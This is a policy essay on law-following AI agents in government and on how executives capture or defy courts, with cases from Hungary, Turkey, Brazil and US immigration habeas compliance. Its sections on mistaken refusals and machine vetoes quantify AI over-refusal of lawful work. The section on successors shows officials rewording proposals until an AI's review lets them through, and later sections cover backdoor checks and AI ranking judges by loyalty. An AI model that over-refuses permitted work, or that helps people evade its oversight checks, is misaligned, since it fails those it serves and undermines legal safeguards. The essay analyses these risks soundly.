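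Relying on judges creates a different concentration of power. A single district judge who could change how every government AI agent interprets a statute would have more immediate power than any judge has today. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of three district judges, drawn at random from around the country, should be the first to hear disputes about the law for AI agents. Even so, a leader would have more to gain from capturing the courts, because whoever controlled them would also control the agents.

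A law-following agent also offers little protection against executive aggrandizement, in which executives usually use the law to expand their power. When Turkey changed the council that oversees judges in 2014, a law-following agent would presumably have processed the new appointments without objection. It might also carry out what Rozenshtein calls perfect enforcement, which can be entirely legal.

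Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects advanced AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law as well as being subject to it, and so to help shape the rules that govern them. Legal doctrine could then become more centralized, more brittle and easier for AI agents to reshape. Kolt thinks AI's capacity to gather information and enforce rules could both strengthen and undermine institutions that depend on the rule of law. One set of an executive's AI agents could draft a regulation or legal opinion that another set then treated as a reason to act. The law would then limit the executive only if courts or legislators outside it still had the final say.

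### Mistaken refusals and machine vetoes

Lack of legal skill is becoming less of an obstacle to building AI that obeys the law. Lawfare notes that an OpenAI model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in the spring of 2025, while an older one, GPT-3.5, earned no better than a B in 2022. But even a very accurate agent could refuse far too often.

Suppose a government's agents receive a million instructions a day, of which one in a thousand is illegal. The agents catch 95 percent of the illegal ones and wrongly refuse 1 percent of the legal ones. They would block 950 illegal instructions and 9,990 legal ones, so about nine refusals in ten would be mistakes. To cut the share of mistakes to half, they would have to refuse fewer than one legal instruction in a thousand. Officials who saw mostly mistaken refusals would soon demand an override button, which a leader who wanted to break the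 law could also use. This is a good reason to start by having agents refuse the most serious violations and breaches of court orders that name a particular act, even though O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to follow a broad range of laws.

Building government AI to refuse unlawful orders gives power to whoever writes its legal tests, even when the refusals are correct. An official who refuses an order can be wrong, but a minister can identify them and question or replace them. If thousands of copies of one model refuse, whoever wrote the tests has in effect vetoed an elected leader's policy. That could be a supplier's engineers, who aren't accountable to any elected official.

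O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agents should follow law instead of a company's ethics. They reason that elected legislatures make laws and courts settle disputes about what they mean, but no similar body settles ethical disputes. They recall the anger in 2024 when Google's image generator, which the company had adjusted to show more diverse people, drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Their argument is convincing about where the rules should come from, but less so about doubtful cases, where the supplier's choice of how to read a statute may matter as much as the statute. Participants at the workshop discussed whether an agent should stick closely to a law's text or follow its purpose, and either choice would favour some policies over others.

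An AI system's veto is weaker while governments still employ people, because a leader whose AI refuses can ask an official to do the job by hand. The decision then falls to a person whom a judge can question under oath and who might feel the shame Parrillo describes. Relying on officials would protect courts much less if the government had already dismissed most of those who might refuse.

### Successors who learn the rules

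A rule that software applies consistently is also easier to learn and get around. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a government that adopts AI in good faith and then hands power to a leader who wants to misuse it. To make the AI's work defensible, the first government sets stable criteria for which actions pass review and which get flagged. The next government inherits these criteria, and its officials can submit a proposal, see why it fails, reword it and try again.

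For example, a new leader might want tax inspectors to harass charities that support the opposition. A law-following agent refuses to audit a list of those charities, and it also refuses criteria that fit only them. It then accepts broader criteria that cover them and a few others, which gives the leader an audit campaign that looks lawful.

In Peterson's model, officials who keep trying are likely to succeed eventually. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of passing review, doing real damage and lasting long enough to matter, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. With twenty attempts at each of ten procedures, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If officials get only two attempts at each procedure, the chance falls to about 18 percent. With human staff, each new attempt would also give someone another chance to refuse or talk to a reporter.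 The figures are invented, but they show why Peterson wants to limit how often officials can test proposals. Peterson would also separate the people who test proposals from those who carry them out, and make harmful decisions quicker to reverse.

Peterson doesn't oppose written rules or audits. In the model, early standardization makes blatant violations easier to catch. Further standardization adds less deterrence but keeps making the gaps easier to find, so at some point it can increase the danger. A later democratic government might repair only part of the system, because public services would by then depend on it.

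This argument is mathematical and uses no data on how governments have behaved. It also assumes that clearer rules leave plenty of doubtful cases to exploit. Peterson acknowledges that if the rules shrink this grey area fast enough, the effect weakens or reverses. The danger still seems real for law-following agents, which would apply similar legal tests thousands of times a day. But these agents could also produce evidence against the people probing them. If the executive hadn't deleted the log, a judge who saw nineteen refused versions of the charity audit could easily infer the purpose of the twentieth.

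### How legislators could require it

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them power. *Law-Following AI* proposes testing agents before deployment and requiring a minimum score for use in sensitive government work. Congress could require this directly by statute, or it could use procurement law to bar agencies from spending money on agents that haven't passed.

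Testing an agent before purchase isn't enough, because the executive could retrain or replace it the next day. The law would need to cover later versions and any system an agency built for itself. Someone outside the executive, such as the Government Accountability Office, would have to test the version in actual use and check it for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an agent behave differently under certain conditions. In the 2026 agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should go further and approve individual systems for particular functions.

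*Law-Following AI* suggests several ways to back up such a law:

- Courts could annul regulatory directives that came from a henchman.
- Congress could let people whom a government henchman harmed sue the federal government for damages, without the usual immunities.
- Government computers could use chips that run only certified agents.

The first two have the advantage that someone other than the executive can start the process.

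Buying from several suppliers could also help, but only if the government divides the work carefully. Suppose three suppliers' agents each have a 90 percent chance of refusing an illegal order, independently of one another. If the order needs all three to act, it succeeds once in a thousand times. If officials can try each agent in turn until one agrees, it succeeds about 27 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a single supplier. Peterson also points to evidence that tricks that defeat one company's model sometimes work on another's, so the refusals may not be independent.

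### Can Congress bind the president's tools?

The president can set legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask but don't answer whether Congress may require the executive branch to use AI agents that would sometimes refuse to follow those interpretations. A supporter of unitary executive theory could argue that if Congress can't protect a commissioner from dismissal, it also can't give the president a workforce that the president may neither direct nor replace. This objection would be strongest for the armed forces, which the Constitution puts under the president's command.

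The best reply is that Congress has always shaped the means a president works with, by creating agencies, deciding what they may spend money on and setting qualifications for many government jobs. The president must also faithfully execute the laws, and so has no constitutional right to software that will break them. The president could still use a law-following agent to reach any lawful goal, or ask a person to do what the agent refused.

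How courts would rule probably depends on how much the statute demands. A law that required agents to obey binding court orders would mostly restate a duty officials already have. It would be much harder to attack than a law that let agents reject the president's legal views on questions no court had decided. The narrower law would still cover the deportation case, but not abuses that never reach a judge.

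This constitutional objection would have little force in Britain, where Parliament can legislate on almost anything, but the government usually controls the majority that would have to pass the law. The US Congress would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. A president who expected to lose the next election might be the most likely to sign, since the law would mostly bind the other party.

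## What happened when executives set out to weaken courts

If obedience to courts depends on politics, we would expect leaders to attack courts when they can withstand the political consequences and stop when they can't. The record since 2010 fits that fairly well. But the leaders who succeeded rarely had to disobey judges for long, because they replaced the judges.

### Hungary and Poland

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to amend the constitution on its own. It soon took away the opposition's say in nominating constitutional judges. That autumn the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on severance pay. Fidesz got around the ruling by amending the constitution to put most budget and tax laws beyond the court's reach, then passing the tax again. In 2011 it enlarged the court from eleven judges to fifteen,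 and by 2013 it had chosen most of them. It also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed about a tenth of them. The European Union's top court ruled against that change in 2012, but few of the judges got their senior posts back.

Voters re-elected Orbán three times after this. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg combines thousands of experts' ratings of countries into scores from 0 to 1. Hungary's score for liberal democracy, which includes checks on the executive, has fallen by 0.451 since 2009. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, rank this as the largest fall among countries whose decline followed a period of stability, and they have classed Hungary as an autocracy since 2018.

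Orbán nevertheless lost the election of April 12, 2026, to Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, notes that Tisza turned 54 percent of the vote into 70 percent of the seats, almost exactly what Fidesz had done four years earlier. A captured court didn't keep Orbán in power, but it's hard to say that voters were defending the judges, because Hungary's economy was in serious trouble. A January 2025 V-Dem policy brief lists economic mismanagement and high-level corruption as typical mistakes of would-be autocrats who fail.

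Magyar has used his two-thirds majority much as Orbán did. On July 13 parliament amended the constitution to remove the country's president, Tamás Sulyok, by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the vote (Šaravanja, 2026, *Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke*). Magyar also moved to dismiss Péter Polt, the head of the Constitutional Court. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026), published in *Visegrad Insight*, calls the two dismissals "perilous but necessary". Two weeks later parliament made Tisza's candidate, Pál Sonnevend, a constitutional judge so quickly that critics compared the process to Orbán's methods (HRT, 2026, *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda*). Sonnevend became the court's president on November 2 (Teraz.sk, 2026, *Maďarský parlament zvolil za predsedu Ústavného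 súdu Pála Sonnevenda*). Whether the new court can restrain Magyar should be clearer once it rules against him on something he cares about.

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won a majority in 2015 but couldn't amend the constitution alone, so it broke rules that Orbán would have rewritten. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes how PiS refused to recognize judges whom the previous parliament had elected to the Constitutional Tribunal and seated its own. In March 2016 the Tribunal struck down a PiS law on how it worked. The government declined to publish the ruling in the official journal, which Polish law requires before a ruling takes effect. The government had little need for such open defiance once PiS had enough judges on the Tribunal and Julia Przyłębska, a judge sympathetic to the party, became the Tribunal's president in December 2016.

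Donald Tusk's coalition defeated PiS in 2023 but lacked the votes to override a presidential veto. The Tribunal obstructed Tusk's attempt to free public media from party control. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, used his own powers and the Tribunal's to resist two bills that would have overhauled the Tribunal. Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, also had PiS's backing. Since March 2024 Tusk's government has itself refused to publish Tribunal rulings, arguing that some of the judges hold their seats unlawfully. It has a good case, but a future government with worse motives could cite the precedent. At the end of 2025, Nord and colleagues counted Poland as recovering but still below its 2015 level.

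Bianchi and colleagues see a general dilemma for a new government that comes in to restore the rules. If it follows them, its predecessor's appointees may block it for years, but if it breaks them to go faster, it weakens respect for them.

### Turkey and El Salvador

Turkey's government controlled judges' careers by 2014. The day after the failed coup of July 2016, the council that oversees judges suspended some 2,700 judges and prosecutors, and the dismissals eventually reached about 4,000. Police detained two members of the Constitutional Court. Nobody could have investigated that many people overnight, so officials almost certainly had lists ready. Investigators later used data from a messaging app, ByLock, to identify supposed followers of Fethullah Gülen, the cleric the government blamed for the coup. In December 2017 prosecutors admitted that the data had wrongly implicated more than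 11,000 phone users.

After the purge, some Turkish judges defied court rulings themselves. In 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled in favour of Can Atalay, an opposition politician who had won a seat in parliament while in prison. The Court of Cassation, which hears criminal appeals, refused to follow the ruling and filed a criminal complaint against the judges behind it. Parliament took away Atalay's seat in January 2024, without any minister having to disobey a court order. V-Dem now treats Turkey's decline as finished because it ended in a stable autocracy.

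In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele announced in April 2020 that he wouldn't obey a ruling against detentions under his pandemic lockdown. His party had no majority in the legislature at the time. When it won one in 2021, it replaced the judges, and Bukele won a second term in 2024 despite constitutional bans on immediate re-election. The legislature abolished presidential term limits the following year. Bukele and PiS both used defiance as a temporary measure until they could capture the court.

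### Israel and Brazil

Benjamin Netanyahu's government tried to take control of Israel's Supreme Court all at once. The plan it announced in January 2023 would have given the governing coalition control over choosing judges and let a bare majority in parliament override the court. Hundreds of thousands of people protested week after week. In late March Netanyahu fired his defence minister, who had asked for a pause, and a general strike followed within hours. Netanyahu then suspended the plan.

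In July his coalition returned with a smaller part of it, a law barring courts from striking down government decisions as extremely unreasonable. More than a thousand air force reservists had threatened to stop volunteering if the law passed, but it passed by 64 votes to none, with the opposition absent. On January 1, 2024, the court struck it down by eight votes to seven.

In March 2025, with Israel at war and the protests smaller, parliament gave politicians more influence over the committee that picks judges, to take effect after the next election. The justice minister also refused to recognize the Supreme Court's new president. The court had won the open confrontation but lost ground in this quieter one. The political view would predict this, since a large and sudden plan gives people something to organize against.

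On September 7, 2021, Brazil's president Jair Bolsonaro told a crowd that he would no longer obey rulings by Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge who was investigating his supporters. Two days later he said in a statement that he had spoken in the heat of the moment. He had already asked the Senate to remove Moraes, but the Senate's president had rejected the request. After losing the 2022 election, Bolsonaro talked to the heads of the armed forces about using emergency measures to stay in power. The army and air force commanders later testified that they had refused. In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison for attempting a coup.

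The court's methods drew criticism well beyond Bolsonaro's supporters. It had opened the main investigation in 2019 without a request from prosecutors and put Moraes in charge. He later sat on the panel that tried Bolsonaro, although the alleged plot included a plan to kill him. In 2024 he blocked the social network X throughout Brazil for more than a month. A court with this much power to protect itself needs checks of its own, and Brazil's has few. I-CONnect's *Brazil in the V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* calls it surprising that V-Dem lists Brazil among the few countries becoming more democratic. Bianchi and colleagues write that prosecuting senior officers has worsened relations with the military and done little to reduce polarization.

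### How often democracies recover

Researchers give very different answers to this, largely because they count different things.

| What they counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Declines that began in democracies since 1994 and have a known outcome | 41 of 49 ended in autocracy (84 percent) | V-Dem |
| Declines now under way that began in democracies | 15 of 28 have already ended in autocracy (54 percent) | Nord and colleagues |
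| Democracies that broke down since 1994 | 54 percent returned to democracy soon afterwards | V-Dem |
| Democracies restored since 1994 | Only two (10.5 percent) kept their level for five years | Bianchi and colleagues |

The first figure leaves out 15 declines whose outcome was not yet known. With those included, 64 percent had ended in autocracy. Neither of the two countries that lasted five years, Malawi and Mali, was a democracy in the sixth.

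The length of a democratic decline seems to matter a great deal for recovery. In successful recoveries, the decline stopped within about four to six years, or roughly one electoral cycle. When V-Dem published its brief, no democracy had returned to its old level after a decline of more than ten years, except possibly Bolivia. Hungary's decline lasted about sixteen years, so a full recovery there would be nearly unprecedented.

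All these figures probably overstate the harm that follows a leader's first attack on a court. V-Dem records a decline only when its index of electoral democracy falls by more than 0.1 in total, through yearly drops of at least 0.01. The index covers elections and freedoms of speech, the press and association, but not judges' power over the executive. A leader who weakened only the courts, or whom protesters stopped early, might therefore never appear in the data. Israel, for example, isn't on the current list of declining countries.

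### Whether strong courts help

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) found that democracies whose courts constrain the executive are more likely to survive. The study used V-Dem data going back to 1900 and looked separately at whether a decline begins and whether it ends in autocracy. Only about one democracy in five avoided breakdown once a decline had started. This kind of evidence is hard to interpret because strong courts tend to exist in countries with other advantages, and a low score for courts may also be a symptom of a leader who is already winning.

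Van Lit (2026), in *Autocratic Counterfactuals*, studied 50 democratic declines that elected leaders had started. For each, he looked for a democracy in the same region that had similar institutions in the two preceding years but didn't decline. He repeated this matching 21 times, each time letting one factor differ and keeping related ones as similar as possible. The factors included the independence of the high court and how often the government obeyed rulings it disliked. Lower ideological polarization made a decline reliably less likely, but no single formal institution did.

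This supports Weingast's argument that citizens can restrain a leader only if they agree on what counts as a violation. But with 50 declines in the study, a moderate benefit from courts could easily go unnoticed. The dating is also odd for Hungary, the case that matters most here. Van Lit starts its decline in 2006, four years before Orbán took office, and so compares its institutions in 2004 and 2005 with Albania's in 2013 and 2014. The study also covers only how declines begin. Courts might do little to deter a leader from starting one and still be important later, as Brazil's court was.

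In *Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights* (2018), the law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg examined whether governments respect the rights in their constitutions more when independent courts can enforce them. Across many countries, they found little sign that courts alone made a difference. In their 2020 book *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, the rights that did seem to work were mostly those exercised through organizations such as unions, religious groups and political parties, which have members and money and can fight back when a government attacks them. In Israel, a union federation called the strike that stopped Netanyahu's plan.

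Leaders evidently think courts are worth attacking. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025) studied the order in which institutions weakened in 63 democratic declines. According to V-Dem's summary of an earlier version, checks within the state, such as courts and legislatures, weakened first, then the media and civil society, and elections last. *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (2025), from Harvard's Ash Center, adds that in the most severe cases the executive took over the legislature and then gradually gained control of the courts. The United States in 2025 looks like the start of that sequence, because V-Dem's score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while its score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

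Media censorship has worsened in 32 of the 44 countries now in decline, more than any other measure. No measure of the courts is among the twenty that have worsened in the most countries. One likely reason is that 16 of the 44 were already autocracies when their decline began, and their courts may have had little independence left to lose.

### The dispute over the measurements

Nearly all of this evidence rests on experts' judgments, which some political scientists doubt. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng used measures that need less interpretation, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits and how many journalists are in jail. They found little sign that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade. They suggested that experts may have become harsher raters because they keep reading about democratic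 crisis.

V-Dem researchers replied that they had looked for such a drift in their ratings and hadn't found it. They also argued that counting election results misses the subtle methods modern leaders prefer. Kaufman (2025) calls the fall in the number of democracies far from trivial, but doesn't think the extent of outright collapse is catastrophic. He adds that such counts miss a much larger number of declines that stop short of collapse.

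Hungary shows why both sides have a point. Little and Meng's method would treat Orbán's defeat as a sign of healthy competition, though V-Dem's experts had called Hungary an autocracy for eight years. The defeat suggests that "autocracy" was too strong a word, or at least that Hungary's government was easier to vote out than the word implies. But election results alone would not have shown that Orbán had chosen most of the judges.

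Court capture is easier to document than the state of democracy in general. Anyone can check how many judges a court has, who appointed them and when a government changed the retirement age, so the accounts of Hungary and Turkey don't depend on experts' subjective judgments. It is harder to measure whether a judge would have ruled differently without pressure. *When Do Courts Resist?* notes that V-Dem has separate indicators for purges, packing and compliance, but researchers still lack a good measure of courts' resistance.

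Without such a measure, the claim that leaders capture courts more often than they defy them rests mainly on well-known cases. These are a biased sample, because a court that nobody dared to attack doesn't make the news. Still, the pattern is fairly consistent. Orbán avoided open defiance at home, PiS and Bukele briefly defied courts while working to capture them, and Bolsonaro threatened defiance when he lacked the votes for anything else.

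### What capture takes and what AI could supply

None of these studies covers AI, so applying them to it requires inference. If most leaders beat courts by changing the judges, an AI workforce that would ignore an injunction is less useful to them than it first appears, because a court they control will seldom issue an injunction they want to ignore. AI would help them more in the years before they control the court, with tasks such as drafting laws, looking for gaps in the constitution, vetting judicial candidates and tracking opponents.

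How much it would help depends on what leaders were short of.

| Country | What the leader needed | Whether AI could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Two-thirds of parliament | Only by helping the party win elections |
| Turkey | Names of judges to remove, and people to replace them | Names yes, with errors; replacements in part |
| Israel | Workers and reservists who would stay on the job | Some office work soon, military work later |
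| Brazil | Senators to remove a judge, generals to back a coup | Not senators; soldiers only with autonomous weapons |

The table leaves out legal drafting because nobody seems to have been short of it. József Szájer, a Fidesz politician, boasted of writing much of Hungary's 2011 constitution on an iPad. Easier drafting would have helped Orbán very little, since he needed seats. It might be more useful to a leader like Netanyahu, with a narrow majority and a hostile public, who could search for dozens of small legal changes that each looked too dull to protest about. Davidson and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI that finds gaps in constitutional safeguards. Opposition lawyers could use the same tools to spot such changes, but they would still have to persuade people to protest over something like an amendment to a committee's rules.

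Monitoring looks like the larger danger. Turkey's government purged thousands of judges using lists and phone records, and it accepted many mistakes. An AI system that read every judgment, social media post and financial disclosure could rank judges by loyalty before any crisis began. AI could also make a purge less disruptive. Removing thousands of judges leaves courts short of experience, but AI that drafted rulings for the inexperienced replacements would keep cases moving. An executive would then face less of a trade-off between control and competence in the courts, like the one Bednar describes in government agencies.

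Speed also matters because successful recoveries have usually stopped the decline within one electoral cycle. Orbán needed about three years to appoint most of the Constitutional Court, and PiS needed about one to take over the Tribunal. If AI helped a less well-prepared leader finish before the next election, voters could not vote that leader out until the court was already under the leader's control. Legislatures still have to vote on each step, though, and AI can't speed up those votes if members object.

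The two cases in which courts held out, Israel and Brazil, complicate the inference. Strikers and reservists helped to stop Netanyahu in 2023, and two military commanders refused to back Bolsonaro after his election defeat. Both leaders depended on people who could refuse, and an obedient AI workforce would remove that dependence. But replacing those people would require much more capable AI than drafting laws or ranking judges does, since Bolsonaro would still have needed the army even if AI agents had replaced every clerk in Brasília.

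## How far officials decide whether court orders are carried out

The first view is about officials like the commanders who turned Bolsonaro down, but few officials ever face a choice like theirs. More often, a judge orders an agency to release someone by a certain day, and its staff comply on time, comply late or don't comply at all. Since January 2025, US judges have issued thousands of orders like this, mostly to an immigration agency whose leaders would rather not obey them.

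The orders come from habeas corpus petitions, which many immigrants filed after the Trump administration began holding them without the bond hearings they would once have had. Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo (2026) count 100,793 cases from January 2025 to December 1, 2026 in *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants*. Filings in the first thirteen months exceeded those under the previous three administrations combined. Astudillo (2026) reviewed more than 70,000 of the cases for *These Judges Take Months to Decide If Immigrants Have Been Unlawfully Detained* and found that most judges rule against the government.

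### Why the counts differ

In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, ordered the acting head of ICE to appear in person. Schiltz had required the agency to give a man called Juan T.R. a bond hearing or release him, and it had done neither. ICE then released him, and Schiltz cancelled the acting head's appearance. But he attached to his order in *Juan T.R. v. Noem* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) a list of 96 orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases since January 1. Schiltz wrote that busy judges had compiled the list in a hurry and had surely made mistakes.

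Daniel Rosen, the US Attorney for Minnesota, told Schiltz that the list was "far beyond the pale of accuracy". His office had checked the first twelve entries, which were not a random sample and included one duplicate. Even by Rosen's account, four of the eleven cases involved a late release or some other violation. The judges then rechecked the whole list. In February the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reported 97 violated orders in 66 of the original cases, and another 113 in 77 new cases.

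Outside the immigration petitions, Just Security lists 34 cases nationwide in which judges raised concerns about non-compliance, over matters as different as food aid, the dismantling of a consumer protection agency and a bankrupt borrower's debt. Among the petitions, it had found at least 740 such cases by June 2026.

The largest count comes from Lawfare, which tracks habeas cases in which the government has defied court orders. Its list had about 300 cases in April (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026, *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*) and 1,444 by December (Pompilio, 2026, *1,444 Cases*).

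| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota judges, January 2026 | Violated orders in Minnesota since January 1 | 96 orders in 74 cases |
| Minnesota judges, February 2026 | The same list corrected, plus more cases | 210 orders in 143 cases |
| Just Security | Non-habeas cases in which judges raised concerns | 34 cases |
| Just Security | Immigration habeas cases, to June 2026 | At least 740 cases |
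| Pompilio | Immigration habeas cases, to December 2026 | 1,444 cases |

Lawfare counts a case once, however many orders the government violated in it. Pompilio explains in *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* that Lawfare includes a case only if a judge ordered something specific and the government didn't fully do it, so a judge's exasperation alone is not enough. The growth in the count since June may be due more to better searching than to worse behaviour by the government, because new petitions have slowed since April.

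Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote programs that searched every federal docket available on CourtListener, a public archive, and people then checked each case the programs found. The search brought together cases from separate courtrooms, where each judge had seen only their own. This is close to what Caputo hopes AI will do for people who watch the government, and a handful of researchers did it.

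The 1,444 cases are about 1.4 percent of all petitions filed. That almost certainly understates the rate of disobedience, because many petitions never led to an order that anyone could violate, and nobody has found every violation. A better figure comes from New Jersey, where Judge Farbiarz made the government count its own failures to comply. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE and immigration judges refuse to comply with habeas orders* reports 52 violations across 547 cases, while Above the Law reports 56. Both counts are about one violation for every ten cases, and another judge later called the government's list incomplete. The rate per order would be lower, because one case can produce several orders.

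New Jersey may also have been worse than most places. Texas accounts for nearly a fifth of all petitions, yet in April Lawfare had found no more than five cases with violations in any Texas district. Officials there may obey judges far more often, but it is at least as likely that nobody has made them count their violations.

### Defiance, overload and error

Lawfare's April list shows what the government failed to do. Some cases appear in several rows.

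| Failure | Cases out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Didn't file a required document, or filed it late | 143 |
| Didn't release someone on time | 110 |
| Added conditions to a release that the order didn't allow | 50 |
| Moved someone out of the district despite an order | 49 |
| Didn't return someone's property | 49 |
| Didn't bring someone back to the district | 36 |
| Didn't hand over evidence | 33 |
| Didn't hold a bond hearing | 30 |
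| Deported someone despite an order | 8 |

Many of these failures look like the work of an overwhelmed office. Some of the filing failures were status reports that arrived an hour late. About 2,900 lawyers had left the Justice Department by mid-November 2025, the journalist Brad Heath told Democracy Now!, and the Minneapolis civil division, which would normally handle the petitions, had lost half its staff. Pompilio and Wittes likewise blame an unmanageable caseload for large numbers of errors.

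But the caseload resulted from the administration's own choices. Schiltz pointed out that it had sent 3,000 ICE agents to Minnesota without preparing for the hundreds of lawsuits that were sure to follow. An official who misses a deadline under those conditions isn't defying the court. But someone higher up decided to make arrests faster than the government could handle the resulting cases, and that decision was closer to recklessness than to accident.

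Other violations are hard to attribute to overload. In one Minnesota case, a judge issued an order at 11:32 a.m. barring ICE from moving a man out of the state. After receiving the order, ICE took him to Texas that afternoon. Politico's *How ICE Defies Judges’ Orders to Release Detainees, Step by Step* describes ICE officials who at times ignored other parts of the government that were trying to ensure compliance.

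*Louisiana judge holds ICE official in contempt* (Nolan, 2026) describes the clearest example of knowing disobedience. A judge had ruled that ICE could not re-detain Ibrahim Mohammed, an Ethiopian man living in Baltimore, without giving him specific reasons and a prompt interview. On July 28, 2026, his last day as acting head of the Baltimore office, Vernon Liggins told his staff to arrest Mohammed anyway, and he testified that he had known about the restriction. Ten agents got into Mohammed's apartment by falsely telling him that his ankle monitor was faulty.

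The re-arrests in Colorado fall somewhere between defiance and mistake. MPR News reports that Nathan Rasper, the acting head of the Denver office, ordered them after colleagues in Minnesota told him that courts there allowed the practice. Two Minnesota judges had accepted it and two had condemned it. Rahman (2026), in *Judge blasts ICE over “ridiculous” justification for migrant arrest*, reports that Rasper's deputy, Nichole Black, testified that her instructions were to re-detain people with "some type of criminality". Apparently, a legal theory of sorts and a superior who wanted the arrests were enough for her to go along.

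Nobody has sorted all 1,444 cases by motive, and the court files often don't contain enough information to do so. Any percentage I gave for deliberate defiance would therefore be unreliable. But most of the April list is paperwork and delay, and flat disobedience such as Liggins's is a small part of what judges have documented.

The government says it obeys court orders. Justice Department lawyer Brett Shumate told an appeals court in September that the department is "always advising our clients to comply with court orders", AP reports. In New Jersey, the official who listed the violations thanked the judge for the chance to do so and promised full compliance. Elsewhere, the department has blamed "rogue judges". Truthdig's *Immigrants File Record Number of Habeas Cases* reports that David Briones, a Texas judge who has generally ruled against the government, replied that in that case there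 were a lot of them.

The administration can fairly say that trial judges were often wrong in the Supreme Court's view, since in 2025 the Court granted most of the government's emergency requests to suspend lower courts' orders. But winning an appeal later doesn't show that the government obeyed the order in the meantime. Reversals also don't explain most of the cases on the April list, such as the one in which ICE kept a man's driving licence without any higher court's permission.

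Pompilio and Wittes were struck that judges eventually got the government to comply in almost every case, after a second order, a hearing or a threat of contempt. Judges were much less successful at holding anyone responsible, and in most cases they never learned who had caused the violation.

### Where the contempt cases stand

The most prominent case began on March 15, 2025, when James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, temporarily barred the government from deporting Venezuelans under an eighteenth-century law. Two planes were already in the air when he told the government to turn them around, according to JURIST's *US appellate court ends contempt inquiry over migrant deportations* (2026). The planes flew on to El Salvador, where the Venezuelans on board spent four months in a notorious prison.

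The Supreme Court threw out Boasberg's order a month later. He continued with a criminal contempt inquiry, reasoning that the reversal did not excuse disobeying the order while it was in force. The government says it complied with his written orders and that his spoken instruction wasn't binding, according to *Boasberg Contempt Hearing for Noem Found on Appeal to Be 'Abuse'* (Larson, 2026).

In April 2026 an appeals panel voted two to one to stop the contempt inquiry. Judge Neomi Rao wrote that the order did not "clearly and specifically" forbid handing the men to El Salvador, so nobody could be guilty of criminal contempt for doing it (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Appeals court shuts down Boasberg contempt inquiry into Trump administration*). Lederman (2026), in *Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, argues that the panel in effect condoned a plan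 by senior officials to disable judicial review. The full appeals court vacated the panel's ruling on June 22 (Eakin 2026, *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*). It heard the case in September and had apparently not ruled by early December.

Much of the September hearing was about who had made the decision. The government says it was Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security. It argues that Boasberg should refer her for contempt and move on, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*. Judge Michelle Childs suggested that Noem "might be a sacrificial lamb", Lynch (2026) reports in *Trump sweating as court appears likely to pave the way*.

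Other judges have gone further than Boasberg has been able to. In August, Judge John deGravelles held Liggins in contempt, apparently the first such finding against an individual ICE leader. In September, Judge Stephanie Gallagher held the administration in contempt for deporting a young Salvadoran man for the second time in a year, violating three of her orders. The government conceded that the deportation was an error. Her public order contains no penalty, though Talking Points Memo's *Judge Finds Trump Admin in Contempt for Wrongful Deportation* notes that the man's lawyers had not yet asked for one. They mainly wanted him back. This fits Parrillo's older finding that judges hold agencies in contempt far more readily than they punish anyone.

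### Officials who held back

Some government lawyers did act in line with the first view. In April 2025 Erez Reuveni, a Justice Department lawyer, admitted in court that the government had deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia by mistake. The department put Reuveni on leave and then fired him. Reuveni later said that Emil Bove, a senior official, had told lawyers before the El Salvador flights that they might have to say "fuck you" to a court. Bove, who is now a federal judge, denies it.

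In Minnesota, Schiltz praised Ana Voss and her colleagues in the US Attorney's office for struggling to get ICE to comply with court orders. Voss and many of the others resigned. Their resignations may have been honourable, but they left fewer people to pass on the next order. Resigning restrains a leader who needs a particular person's signature more than it restrains one who doesn't mind the work going undone.

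Even when an action needs an official's signature, an official who refuses to sign may be easy to replace. In February 2025 the Justice Department told Danielle Sassoon, the acting US Attorney in Manhattan, to drop a corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. She and several other prosecutors resigned instead, before another lawyer agreed to sign the request. The refusals caused the department some embarrassment and delayed it by about four days. The judge then dismissed the case permanently, which kept the administration from pressuring Adams by threatening to revive the charges.

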